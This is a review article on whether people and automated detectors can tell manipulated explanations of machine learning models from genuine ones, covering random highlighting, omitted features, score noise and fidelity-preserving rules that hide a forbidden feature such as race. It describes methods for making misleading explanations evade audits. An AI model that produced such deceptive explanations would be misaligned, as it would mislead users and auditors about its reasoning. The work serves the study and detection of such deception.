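# How well people detect manipulated explanations of machine learning models

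## What people are asked to judge when they evaluate an explanation

Many of the machine learning models used to classify text, analyse medical scans and score loan applications are too complex for anyone to trace how an input led to an output. Research in explainable AI tries to develop methods for explaining these outputs. An explanation is anything a system presents to a person as the reason for a model's output, such as highlighted words, a coloured map over an image, a list of scores, a rule or a paragraph of text. Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people what they think of them. These opinions are weak evidence of an explanation's quality if the same people would have been just as satisfied with one that someone had altered or invented.

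In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) used a customer review that calls a company's support team "absolutely worthless" and complains that nobody has been able to process a refund. A language model classified the review as negative. The reader sees the review with five words highlighted, supposedly those that did most to produce the label. Few people would dispute the label, but they cannot see whether the model used those words. Random highlighting would have the same format, and Rahimi and Jain highlighted random words in half of their reviews to find out whether readers would object.

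### Kinds of explanation

The five highlighted words are a simple case of a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, also called a saliency map, with stronger colour where the score is higher. Three attribution methods come up again and again:

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many randomly changed copies of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights serve as the scores.
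- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the features, according to how much each one changes it on average when added to different combinations of the others.
- Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) uses the gradients at a late layer of an image network to colour the regions that count most towards a given class.

Other explanations are rules, such as "if the review mentions a refund, the output is negative". A rule can cover a single decision or summarise the whole model, and it often comes from a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of user studies, Ma (2024) found that LIME and SHAP were widely used and rules much less so. The remaining explanations are written reasons, which a language model may give along with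 its answer or another program may write afterwards.

All of these leave something out. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that only the full model, with all its weights, fully describes how a deep neural network works. Even an unaltered explanation is therefore a simplification at best, and possibly a poor one.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

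Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A third term, fidelity, is the share of cases in which the explanation and the model give the same output. It applies when the explanation can itself make predictions, as a rule can.

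An invented example shows how plausibility, fidelity and faithfulness differ. Suppose a model labels a review negative whenever it contains the word "refund", and uses no other information. Out of 100 reviews, 40 contain "refund", 40 contain an insult, and 35 of these contain both. Someone summarises the model with the rule "negative if the review contains an insult". The rule has a fidelity of 90%, because it agrees with the model on the 35 reviews that have both features and the 55 that have neither. It is also very plausible, since a person would look for insults. But it is unfaithful, because insults play no part in the model's decisions. The correct rule about refunds is faithful and has a fidelity of 100%, but many readers would find it odd. If a happy customer writes that her refund arrived the same day, the model will label her review negative, which a reader who believed the insult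 rule would not expect.

Someone who sees only one review, its label and the explanation can judge plausibility by comparing the explanation with what they would have looked for themselves, but they cannot see how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation, and they advise researchers not to use human ratings in faithfulness tests.

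This is right for a single case, but perhaps too strict in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the principle that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's output on similar inputs. On that view, people can gather evidence about faithfulness if they see enough of the model's behaviour. In the example above, a reader who could delete the insult from a review and see the label stay negative would start to doubt the insult rule after one or two tries. Without such cases, readers can only get from "this makes sense" to "this is what the model did" by assuming that the model works the way a person would. That assumption fails for models that get good results by a shortcut, which are the ones an auditor most wants to catch.

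Researchers with access to the model can also run tests, such as erasing the highest-scoring words and checking whether the output changes. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. In practice, checks are even less rigorous. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners, mostly academics, how they had checked the correctness of explanations in a recent project, and allowed several answers. The most common answer, given by 44.1%, was comparison with expert knowledge, which is a judgement of plausibility. So is the reasoning of the 14.7% who made no check but assumed the explanations were correct because they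 matched expectations.

Researchers also disagree about whether explanations should aim to be plausible. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists plausibility among the properties an explanation should have, arguing that people accept and interpret plausible explanations more easily. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. The second position seems more useful for detection, because a party that wants to mislead will make its explanations as plausible as it can.

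### Four questions that studies run together

When a paper reports that people "evaluated" an explanation, the participants may have judged whether they liked it, whether they could follow it, whether it helped them understand the model better, or whether they would notice if it were false.

Liking is the easiest to measure, through ratings of trust, preference or helpfulness. Ratings of one's own understanding also belong here because they record an impression. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer, and divided them into five groups of 25. One group also saw the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that the model DeepSeek R1 had generated before its answer. Another saw an argument for the answer that a different model,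 DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. Participants rated the argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of responses, against 56.5% for the trace, even though the argument had played no part in producing the answer. Nobody has shown that the traces are faithful, so the result does not show that participants preferred a false account to a true one.

Following an explanation means understanding what it encodes, which is harder than it looks. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), participants rated how important a highlighted word was. Their ratings rose with the strength of the colour, as they should, but also varied with the word's length, its emotional tone and the length of the sentence. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the effect of word length again with different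 texts, for both SHAP scores and random ones. Two people can form different beliefs about the model from the same highlighting, even before they consider whether the highlighting is true.

To measure understanding, researchers need a task with right and wrong answers. They usually use forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, the understanding people report often differs from what they demonstrate.

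Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, measured several of these things with the same materials. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. The AI explained its judgement by showing similar meals ("inductive" explanations) or listing the ingredients it had recognised ("deductive" explanations). In one experiment, with 183 people in the analysis, participants had to predict the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals. In another experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they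 gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists.

Catching wrong advice is similar to noticing a false explanation, but not the same. When the simulated AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, the ingredient list named avocados and bacon. The list misdescribed the food on the plate but accurately showed what the AI had identified, so a person who objected to it had used an accurate explanation to find a fault in the model. A false explanation could hide that fault by listing apples and beets.

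An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. Moshkovitz and colleagues want human studies to measure performance on a concrete task instead of asking users whether an explanation seems plausible, satisfying or faithful. They accept that faithfulness may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on one output. It matters a great deal to someone checking a model for bias, and the imaginary heatmap would be useless for that even if it improved users' decisions.

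The question about false explanations can serve as a check on the other three. In an altered explanation, an experimenter keeps the input, the output and the layout the same but changes the explanation so that it no longer shows what the explanation method produced. It works much like a placebo in a drug trial, because its link to the model is cut or weakened. If people give the altered version the same ratings as the original, their ratings did not depend on that link. If they predict the model's outputs equally well with either version, they were probably relying on the input and their own idea of the right answer. People can also follow a false explanation correctly, for example by reading a random heatmap without a mistake, but the more accurately they read it, the more closely their understanding of the model matches a false account. The ability to follow an explanation is therefore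 useful only if the explanation is sound or the reader can tell when it isn't.

Detection means telling altered explanations from unaltered ones better than chance, so a study needs people's responses to both kinds to show it. Failure is more informative than success, because it shows that people's approval of an explanation is little evidence about the model. People who succeed may have rejected the altered version simply because it looked silly, and might have accepted a false explanation with more sensible-looking words. Their success also doesn't show whether the unaltered explanation was faithful.

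### How often researchers ask people at all

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the explainable AI papers that report any test of their explanations on people. They searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers and preprints with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract, excluding reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user interview". Three people scored each of the 253 and excluded 16 as off topic. They found some form of human evaluation in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 are 0.7% of the full 18,254.

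That figure is better read as a minimum. The researchers scored only the 253 papers and in effect counted the other 18,001 as having no human test. But their search terms left out "user study" and "participants", which many authors would use to describe such a test. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers from healthcare alone, which makes 128 for the entire field look low. Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and note that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%.

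Moshkovitz and colleagues estimate a slightly higher share. They had a language model classify the claims in 617 papers on explainability from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. About 11% claimed a user study, while 56% claimed a test of faithfulness. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference, 19 to 20% claimed a user study. The classification is rough, since the researchers checked only 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but a range of one paper in ten to one in five is more believable than one in 140.

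Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as having a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many of the 128, participants judged little more than whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one had grammatical errors or obvious logical flaws.

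## How explanations are altered, and what could be detected in principle

When one of two explanations contains grammatical errors, people can reject it without thinking about the model. A test of detection therefore needs altered explanations without such errors, in the same format as the reference explanation (the unaltered one). Researchers have produced these in at least six ways, which differ in how much a careful reader could notice. Some of the alterations can't be detected from a single case.

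### Six kinds of alteration

The simplest alteration is to highlight words at random, as Rahimi and Jain did in half of their reviews. They highlighted five random words and excluded the true top five. All the highlights looked alike, so readers could not tell which word had scored highest. Excluding the true top five makes this alteration easier to detect. If the model relied on the words that express the opinion, the random highlights must fall on other words, and a careful reader might notice that "absolutely worthless" is not highlighted while "team" or "multiple" is.

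However, odd highlighting does not prove tampering. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* also used random scores, on the grounds that genuine scores should reflect the model's reasoning, which may not make sense. A reader who rejects every odd explanation will catch many random ones, but will also reject faithful explanations of models that rely on odd words.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, altered genuine Grad-CAM scores for the words of a text by omission or by noise. For omission, they set the scores of chosen words to zero wherever those words occurred. For noise, they multiplied every score by 1 + r, drawing a new r at random between −k and k each time. With k = 0.8, a score of 0.6 can end up anywhere from 0.12 to 1.08. Neither alteration highlights a word that had no highlighting before, so both look less conspicuous than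 random highlighting. Noise changes only how strongly the words are highlighted, and few readers have a firm idea of how strong each highlight should be. An omitted word looks the same as a word that played no part in the model's prediction.

Experimenters can also keep the image and show a heatmap made for a different model. Whether anyone could notice depends on the explanation method. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for a properly trained network with heatmaps for a network that had random weights or had learned from random labels. Only two of the methods tested fully passed both checks. With most methods, the heatmap for a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had learned to recognise digits or could only guess. People who fail to tell such heatmaps apart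 have made no mistake, because there is barely any visible difference. In some cases, a numerical comparison revealed a difference that people could not see. Chaszczewicz also reports a later objection that the resemblance may come from a particular combination of network, method and task, so it does not show that a method is insensitive to the model's weights in general.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people artificial curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The explanation highlighted a stretch of each curve, which overlapped the stretch that determined the AI's output by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback and then of 20 more without it. They had no prior knowledge of such curves, so they could not tell from a single curve that the highlighting was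 misplaced. At most, they could notice over the 20 curves with feedback that the highlighted shapes did not reliably match the classes. Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The experiment measured prediction, so it bears on detection only indirectly, but it suggests that a larger alteration need not have a larger effect.

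The remaining kind is a written reason for a wrong answer, which strictly counts as an altered explanation only if someone has changed or invented it. Baer and colleagues describe three earlier studies in which people classified birds or architectural styles or solved logic puzzles, with some explanations that were wrong or inconsistent. The wrong explanations made people's answers worse, even though people could in principle have checked them against the picture or the puzzle. A reader who knows the subject has a good chance of spotting such errors, but can check only the answer and not how the model reached it. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that participants gave higher quality ratings when the AI's answer was right, and that among written explanations, the kind of explanation made no detectable difference. A low rating for the reason behind a wrong answer may therefore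 reflect a judgement of the answer.

Outside experiments, people alter explanations to mislead. Schneider and colleagues mention insurers that illegally use health data, companies that want to hide how their system works, and a bank employee who rejects a loan applicant out of dislike and invents an AI recommendation to justify it. Someone who controls the system can change a finished explanation, look for a more acceptable explanation of the same outputs, or adjust the model so that the unaltered output of a standard explanation method is misleading.

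### Measuring the size of an alteration

Schneider and colleagues measure how close an altered feature attribution is to the reference with the formula

closeness = 1 − ‖H* − H‖ / ‖H*‖

H* is the list of scores in the reference explanation, and H is the list in the altered one. The double bars denote the magnitude of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Identical explanations have a closeness of 1. Schneider and colleagues call this quantity "explanation fidelity", but it is largely unrelated to the fidelity of a rule, which concerns outputs.

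Suppose three words have the scores H* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The Euclidean length of this list is √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.678. Setting the largest score to zero gives H = (0, 0.3, 0.1). The two lists differ by 0.6 in one place, so the closeness is 1 − 0.6/0.678, or about 0.12. Setting the smallest score to zero instead gives a closeness of 1 − 0.1/0.678, or about 0.85.

This is a reasonable measure of how much of the explanation has been lost, but it may not match what a reader notices. If the word with the score of 0.6 is "the", dropping it makes the explanation look more sensible, so a reader will be less likely to object to the version with a closeness of 0.12 than to the original. Doubling every score gives a closeness of 0, and so does erasing them all. But on a heatmap that scales its colours to the highest score, the doubled version looks identical to the original, while the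 erased version is blank.

How a map is displayed also affects whether people accept it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps captured a given object in a photograph. Each person judged 60 photographs, with nine versions of each map that differed in which scores they showed. People accepted an average of 3.59 versions when the map covered more than the object and 2.41 when it covered too little. In one case, a participant who saw the map as a heatmap accepted six versions, while another who saw the same map as a plain mask accepted three. Responses also varied considerably among maps with nearly the same overlap score. The evidence is indirect because participants had no reference explanation, but it suggests that people are less likely to notice an altered heatmap if it spills over the edge of an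 object than if it leaves part of the object uncovered.

People's performance on a task is also a poor measure of how much an explanation has been altered. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on saliency maps, reports that even major distortions usually left performance unchanged. The review suggests that map quality makes no difference when people don't need the map for the task. In a simulated quality inspection where the highlights were relevant to the task, misplaced highlights lowered performance below the level reached without any explanation.

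The formula cannot detect a false report of the model's output, because its reference is the explanation for the *reported* output. If someone reports "negative" when the model's output was "positive", and shows the genuine heatmap for "negative", the closeness is 1, the maximum. Schneider and colleagues used this combination in their user study.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

A reader could test a rule against the model's outputs instead of looking for a reference explanation. This tests the rule's fidelity, but Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead.

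Their example has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in every case in the data. The model outputs 1 if x₂ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is the same rule with x₁ in place of x₂. It matches the model's output in every case, so its fidelity is 100%. But x₂ is a feature the model should not use, such as race, while x₁ is one that users consider legitimate. The explanation therefore looks acceptable even though the model uses x₂.

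More cases of the same kind would not help the reader, because the rule gives the right output in all of them. The reader can expose the rule only with an input in which the two features have different values. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the rule gives 1 and the model gives 0. The data contain no such case, so someone has to construct one and run the model on it.

Real features seldom coincide perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a result for features that merely overlap. Suppose that the best explanation of a model, with no restriction on features, disagrees with the model in 5% of cases. A second model, which may not use the forbidden feature, disagrees with the original in 3% of cases, because the permitted features allow a good guess at the forbidden one. Requiring the explanation of this second model to contain only acceptable features adds one percentage point of disagreement.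 Then there is an explanation without the forbidden feature that disagrees with the original model in at most 5 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 12% of cases. The 3% counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to the restricted one and back. Anyone who accepts 88% fidelity could be misled by that explanation.

The result relies on the simple assumption that users trust a model if its explanation includes the features they expect, omits the forbidden ones and has high enough fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this assumption on experts in law and criminal justice. Even if most people don't behave this way, the two-feature example holds for any reader, however thorough, who sees only ordinary cases.

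### What a reader can and cannot work out from the outputs

Schneider and colleagues study what someone could detect from inputs, reported outputs and explanations without access to the model, and prove one negative and one positive result.

The negative result is that consistent lying about labels cannot be detected from the labels and explanations alone. A deceiver could take a model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, always report the opposite label, and show the genuine heatmap for the reported label. An honest model trained on data with all the labels swapped would give the same label and heatmap for every picture, so no method could tell the two apart from this output. Only someone who knows what a cat looks like can see that something is wrong. Schneider and colleagues note that a similar proof would work for explanations, for example if someone consistently reversed the sign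 of every score.

Differences in subject knowledge hardly matter with cats and dogs or angry reviews, since almost everyone knows enough, but they matter a great deal with unfamiliar material such as the artificial curves that Baer and colleagues used. Even then, knowing the subject only helps people check the label. To check an explanation, they would need to know something about the model.

The positive result is that omission can be detected. If a deceiver hides a feature, its score is zero in every explanation, which implies that the feature never affects the output. Two inputs that differ only in that feature but produce different outputs disprove this. For example, a bank might accept one loan application and reject another that differs only in the applicant's sex. The same test exposes the misleading rule in Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, because changing x₂ while keeping x₁ fixed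 can change the output.

This proof depends on reading a score of zero as "no effect", but real explanations are often less strict. A display that highlights only the top five words leaves the sixth unmarked, even though it may have some effect. An imperfect method can also miss an influential word without any interference. A revealing pair therefore shows that an explanation is incomplete, but further evidence is needed to show that someone tampered with it.

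*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) considers a person who can only send inputs to a company's model and read the answers. It compares them to someone turned away from a club by a bouncer who objects to their skin colour but blames their shoes. The rejected person can't check this unless they see another guest admitted in the same shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never expose a hidden feature, because some model that ignores the feature would always have given the same output for that input. With two possible outputs, half of all conceivable models that ignore it would have done so. Exposing the feature therefore takes at least two cases whose explanations conflict, and such pairs are hard to find.

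To find out how rare revealing pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers labelled as good or bad credit risks. They chose four features a bank might want to hide: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status, which the data combines into one feature. For 50 customers, they replaced these features with the values of other real customers. Replacing all four at once changed the output in 4.25% of tests on average, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. At these rates, and if the tests are independent, a person would need about 107 and 1,700 tests respectively for a 99% chance of finding at least one revealing pair. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures of 160 and 2,555. Random values changed the output more often, in about 8% of tests, but they produced artificial customers that a company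 might recognise as a probe. A company can also limit how many queries each user may send.

In an experiment, a participant shown ten pairs built to differ in all four features would have only about a 35% chance of seeing one that reveals an omission, and most participants see no pairs. Someone shown ten unrelated customers, each with an explanation, would have practically no chance of discovering an omission unless they already suspected which feature was missing and had some other way to test it.

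### What automated detectors can do

A computer program can compare far more cases than a person can, so its results give some idea of how much evidence of manipulation the explanations contain. Schneider and colleagues built several detectors and tried them on film reviews, which their model classified as positive or negative, and on abstracts of scientific papers, which it sorted into seven fields. The model classified 87% of the reviews and 75% of the abstracts correctly.

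In one approach, supervised detection, Schneider and colleagues trained a neural network on examples that each contained a text, its word scores, the reported label, and a tag for whether the label and the explanation were truthful. When the alterations were very small, the network's accuracy on new examples was rarely above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the alterations passed a certain strength, accuracy exceeded 90% in every scenario. Schneider and colleagues summarize these results as more than 80% accuracy for seemingly minor deception, given sufficient domain knowledge.

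The "domain knowledge" in that sentence is a large set of examples that someone has already tagged correctly, with the same kind of alteration as in the test. Accuracy fell as the researchers replaced more of the tags with wrong ones, though it often stayed above chance with 32% wrong. They also used only texts that the truthful model had classified correctly. This makes false labels much easier to detect, because any label that doesn't fit the text must be a deception. In real use, it could also be a mistake by the model. Slight noise on the scores was the hardest alteration to detect, and in some of those tests the network's accuracy was close to chance even on its own training examples.

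The other approach needs no labeled examples. The detector collects the suspect model's outputs and trains 35 substitute models to reproduce them. It then applies the explanation method to each substitute and averages the scores. If the suspect explanations are much further from this average than the substitutes' own explanations are, they are worth investigating. Another version checks whether a program can recover the reported outputs from the suspect explanations as well as from the substitutes'. The comparison with the average was much better at finding omissions and reliably found even small ones. When explanations were altered by adding noise, the detectors caught every case at k = 0.8 but missed some at lower values.

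The reason lies in how much honest models differ from each other. Let a be the genuine score of a word and m its average score across the substitutes. With noise of strength k, the expected squared distance between the altered score and the average is

(a − m)² + a²k²/3

The left-hand term is present even without deception, and the right-hand term is what the noise adds. If a is 0.6 and differs from the average by 0.2, the left-hand term is 0.04. Noise with k = 0.8 adds about 0.077, which should be detectable when summed over many words. Noise with k = 0.2 adds about 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Because of the squares, hiding one high-scoring word is easier to detect than hiding two words with half that score each. As expected, detection became harder when the researchers made the substitutes more varied.

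To use this approach, an investigator must know which explanation method the system is supposed to use, have a good idea of what sort of model it is, and have enough outputs to train substitutes. A participant in a typical study has none of this knowledge or data, and sees shades of colour or a few highlighted words instead of exact scores. Participants do know the language and the subject, so they could be more accurate than a detector. But where a trained detector with exact scores and thousands of examples does little better than guessing, a person's failure on ten examples is unsurprising.

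### When failure counts as the participant's failure

Before a researcher can conclude from a failure to detect alterations that people are careless, gullible or unskilled, the participants must have had something to find and the means to find it. What they need depends on the alteration:

| Alteration | What a participant needs |
|---|---|
| Random highlighting | Examples of genuine highlighting from the same method, including odd ones |
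| Omission of a feature | Pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature and have different outputs, or a way to edit inputs and see the new output |
| Noise on the scores | A display that shows differences in strength, and the reference explanation or many similar cases for comparison |
| Heatmap from another model | Heatmaps that visibly differ between the two models, and cases in which the models behave differently |
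| Loss of overlap with the true region | Enough cases with outputs to learn which region matters |
| Written reason for a wrong answer | Enough knowledge to check the reason, and a question that separates the reason from the answer |

Participants also need to know what the explanation is supposed to show. Someone who thinks highlighted words are "words worth reading" has no reason to object if the highlighting is random.

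By this standard, a reader who accepts random highlighting on an angry review has missed a visible clue, although a genuine explanation might also look odd. But if someone removes the applicant's sex from the explanation of a single loan decision and leaves it looking tidy, the explanation contains no clue that the reader could have noticed.

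## How detection is measured

Researchers can only tell whether people noticed a visible clue in an altered explanation by what those people say or do. Some researchers ask directly whether the explanation is genuine. More often, researchers ask something else, such as whether people trust the explanation, and infer detection from the answers. The measured detection rate depends on the question as much as on the alteration, because a person can find an explanation odd and still agree with the label, trust the system and follow its advice.

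### What participants are asked

The most direct measure is to show people an explanation and ask whether someone has altered it. Researchers also need to ask about unaltered explanations, to learn how often people wrongly call those altered. The user study in *XPlainVerse* (2026), a benchmark for deepfake detection, shows why, although its participants judged images rather than explanations. They called 46.1% of one set of fake images manipulated, but they also said this of 32.7% of the real images, so much of their apparent success came from a general suspicion of images.

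Participants in that study could also answer "not sure", and researchers have to decide how to count such answers. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people judged whether their online teammates were humans or AI systems, and the researchers left "not sure" answers out when calculating how well people could tell the two apart. Leaving them out avoids treating doubt as a guess, but if people are mostly unsure about the hard cases, it also makes them look better at the task than they are.

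Asking outright also warns people that some explanations may be false. They will probably look harder than they would in ordinary use, and may become suspicious of every explanation. The result may therefore overstate what people would notice without a warning. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) adds that people can guess true-or-false answers correctly by luck, so a few items per person are a poor measure of that person's ability.

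Another way to measure detection is to show participants two explanations of the same output and ask which one is altered. Because they have to pick one, a general tendency to accept explanations can't affect the answer. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) used a related task. Observers saw a genuine and a manipulated face for reference, then judged whether another image was genuine or manipulated. Such comparisons are easier than detecting manipulation in real use. A missing highlight may stand out when the altered explanation is next to the unaltered one, but a loan applicant or a doctor sees only one explanation. If participants are instead asked which explanation is *better*, they can choose the more plausible one without suspecting anything.

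Researchers can also show people two explanations and ask how much they differ. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) did this for the PASTA dataset in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They recruited 24 people in India, trained them in the basics of deep learning and explanation methods, and collected five ratings per question for each of about 21,100 explanations. For two of the six questions, participants saw an image and its explanation beside a perturbed copy of the image (blurred, cropped or darkened, for example) and that copy's explanation, then answered "to what extent has the explanation changed?" One question used light perturbations that left the model's prediction the same, and the other used strong perturbations that could change it.

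Nobody had tampered with these explanations, and each was what the method produced for the image beside it, so a participant who reported a large change had not detected a false explanation. Kazmierczak and colleagues also computed how much each explanation changed when they added random noise to the image. The results correlated only weakly with the participants' ratings of change (0.10 to 0.17). These correlations do not show that participants were poor at seeing changes, because the participants had seen images altered by blurring, cropping and the like instead of that noise, so the ratings and the computation concerned different pairs of explanations. To use the question as a test of detection, a researcher would have to keep the image fixed and alter only the explanation. Some pairs would also have to be identical, because people may report a slight change even where there is none.

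Sometimes researchers ask about such differences only once, at the end. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), groups received explanations with different properties, presented as information from an "alien researcher", and then rated statements such as "Information from the alien researcher does not change much." The ratings mostly differed between groups as the researchers had intended. But faithful explanations also scored highly on a statement about narrowing down what to look at, which was meant to measure a different property. The researchers suspect that participants read it as a question about usefulness. A difference in ratings therefore shows that people noticed something, but it may not be the property the statement was meant to measure.

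Asking people whether an explanation supports the output doesn't put them on their guard, but their answers can depend on whether the label is right, whether the highlighted words fit the label, or whether the highlighting looks genuine. Schneider and colleagues asked only "Is the classification correct?", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.74 when the label and heatmap were truthful and 3.58 when the label was false and the heatmap matched it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Participants could have answered by reading the review and ignoring the heatmap. The result is therefore better evidence of a slight ability to notice false labels than of what Schneider and colleagues conclude, that people can collectively detect deceptive explanations.

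Trust ratings measure detection even less directly. The PASTA participants rated whether each explanation matched how they would explain the prediction themselves, and whether it could be trusted overall. The two ratings were highly correlated and had almost identical averages, 2.83 and 2.82. Neither had a correlation above 0.12 with any of the computed measures of faithfulness. Those measures are only proxies, but the participants seem to have trusted an explanation when it matched their own reasoning, which makes the trust rating a measure of plausibility.

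Finally, researchers can observe people's decisions instead of their opinions. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 participants rated their belief in news headlines before and after an AI's verdict. Some saw only a false verdict and others also saw a false explanation for it, so the researchers could separate the explanation's effect from the verdict's. This measures influence, which often matters more in practice than detection. But a person may notice that an explanation is poor and still accept the verdict, or notice nothing and keep their original view. Decisions can show that a false explanation did harm, but researchers need to ask another question to find out whether anyone recognized it as false.

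### Rahimi and Jain's survey

The survey by Rahimi and Jain illustrates how much depends on the measure. They took ten reviews at random from Amazon and Tripadvisor and had a language model classify each as positive or negative. They highlighted words at random in five of the reviews. In the other five, they highlighted the words that scored highest on a gradient-based method, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each word. They then shuffled the reviews and sent them to 56 people through email lists.

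For each review, participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the model's classification. They received a point if they agreed when the highlighting was genuine or disagreed when it was random.

| | Average | Median | Most common score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine highlighting | 4.02 of 5 | 4 | 4 | 2–5 |
| Random highlighting | 2.41 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0–5 |
| All ten reviews | 6.43 of 10 | 6 | 5 | 4–9 |

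A person who accepted everything would score 5, and one who tossed a coin would average 5. The participants' average was higher. Rahimi and Jain report no significance test, but the average would be more than four standard errors above 5 even if the scores were spread as widely as a range of 4 to 9 allows. Participants accepted genuine highlighting about 80% of the time and random highlighting about 52% of the time.

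Rahimi and Jain conclude that people accept explanations too uncritically, which is a fair reading of the 52%. They suspect that participants thought up a connection between the label and the highlighted words, however improbable. They recognise that this would also cast doubt on the good result for genuine highlighting, because people may have accepted those words for the same reason.

The survey asked whether the explanation supported the classification, not whether anyone had tampered with it. Rahimi and Jain treated the model's labels as correct because it had been right on 95% of its test data, and they describe the answers as agreement with the prediction. A participant who thought the question was about whether the prediction was right should have agreed all ten times, even after noticing that the highlighting was strange. Those who disagreed may have found the words unconvincing without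 suspecting that anyone had chosen them at random. The survey may therefore underestimate or overestimate how many people would have said "altered" if asked.

Each review also appeared with only one kind of highlighting. If the five reviews with random highlighting were less clearly positive or negative than the others, people would have objected to them more often regardless of the highlighting. Showing each review with both kinds of highlighting, to different people, would have ruled this out.

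### Separating detection from a leaning towards acceptance

The score of 6.43 reflects both how well people could tell the two kinds of highlighting apart and how willing they were to object at all. Researchers should separate the two, and can use signal detection theory to measure each. The theory assumes that every explanation seems odd to the reader to some degree, which varies from case to case. Altered explanations seem odder on average, but the bell curves for altered and unaltered explanations overlap. The reader objects whenever the oddness exceeds a personal threshold.

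A hit is an altered explanation that the reader judges to be altered, and a false alarm is an unaltered one that the reader judges to be altered. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the usual formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

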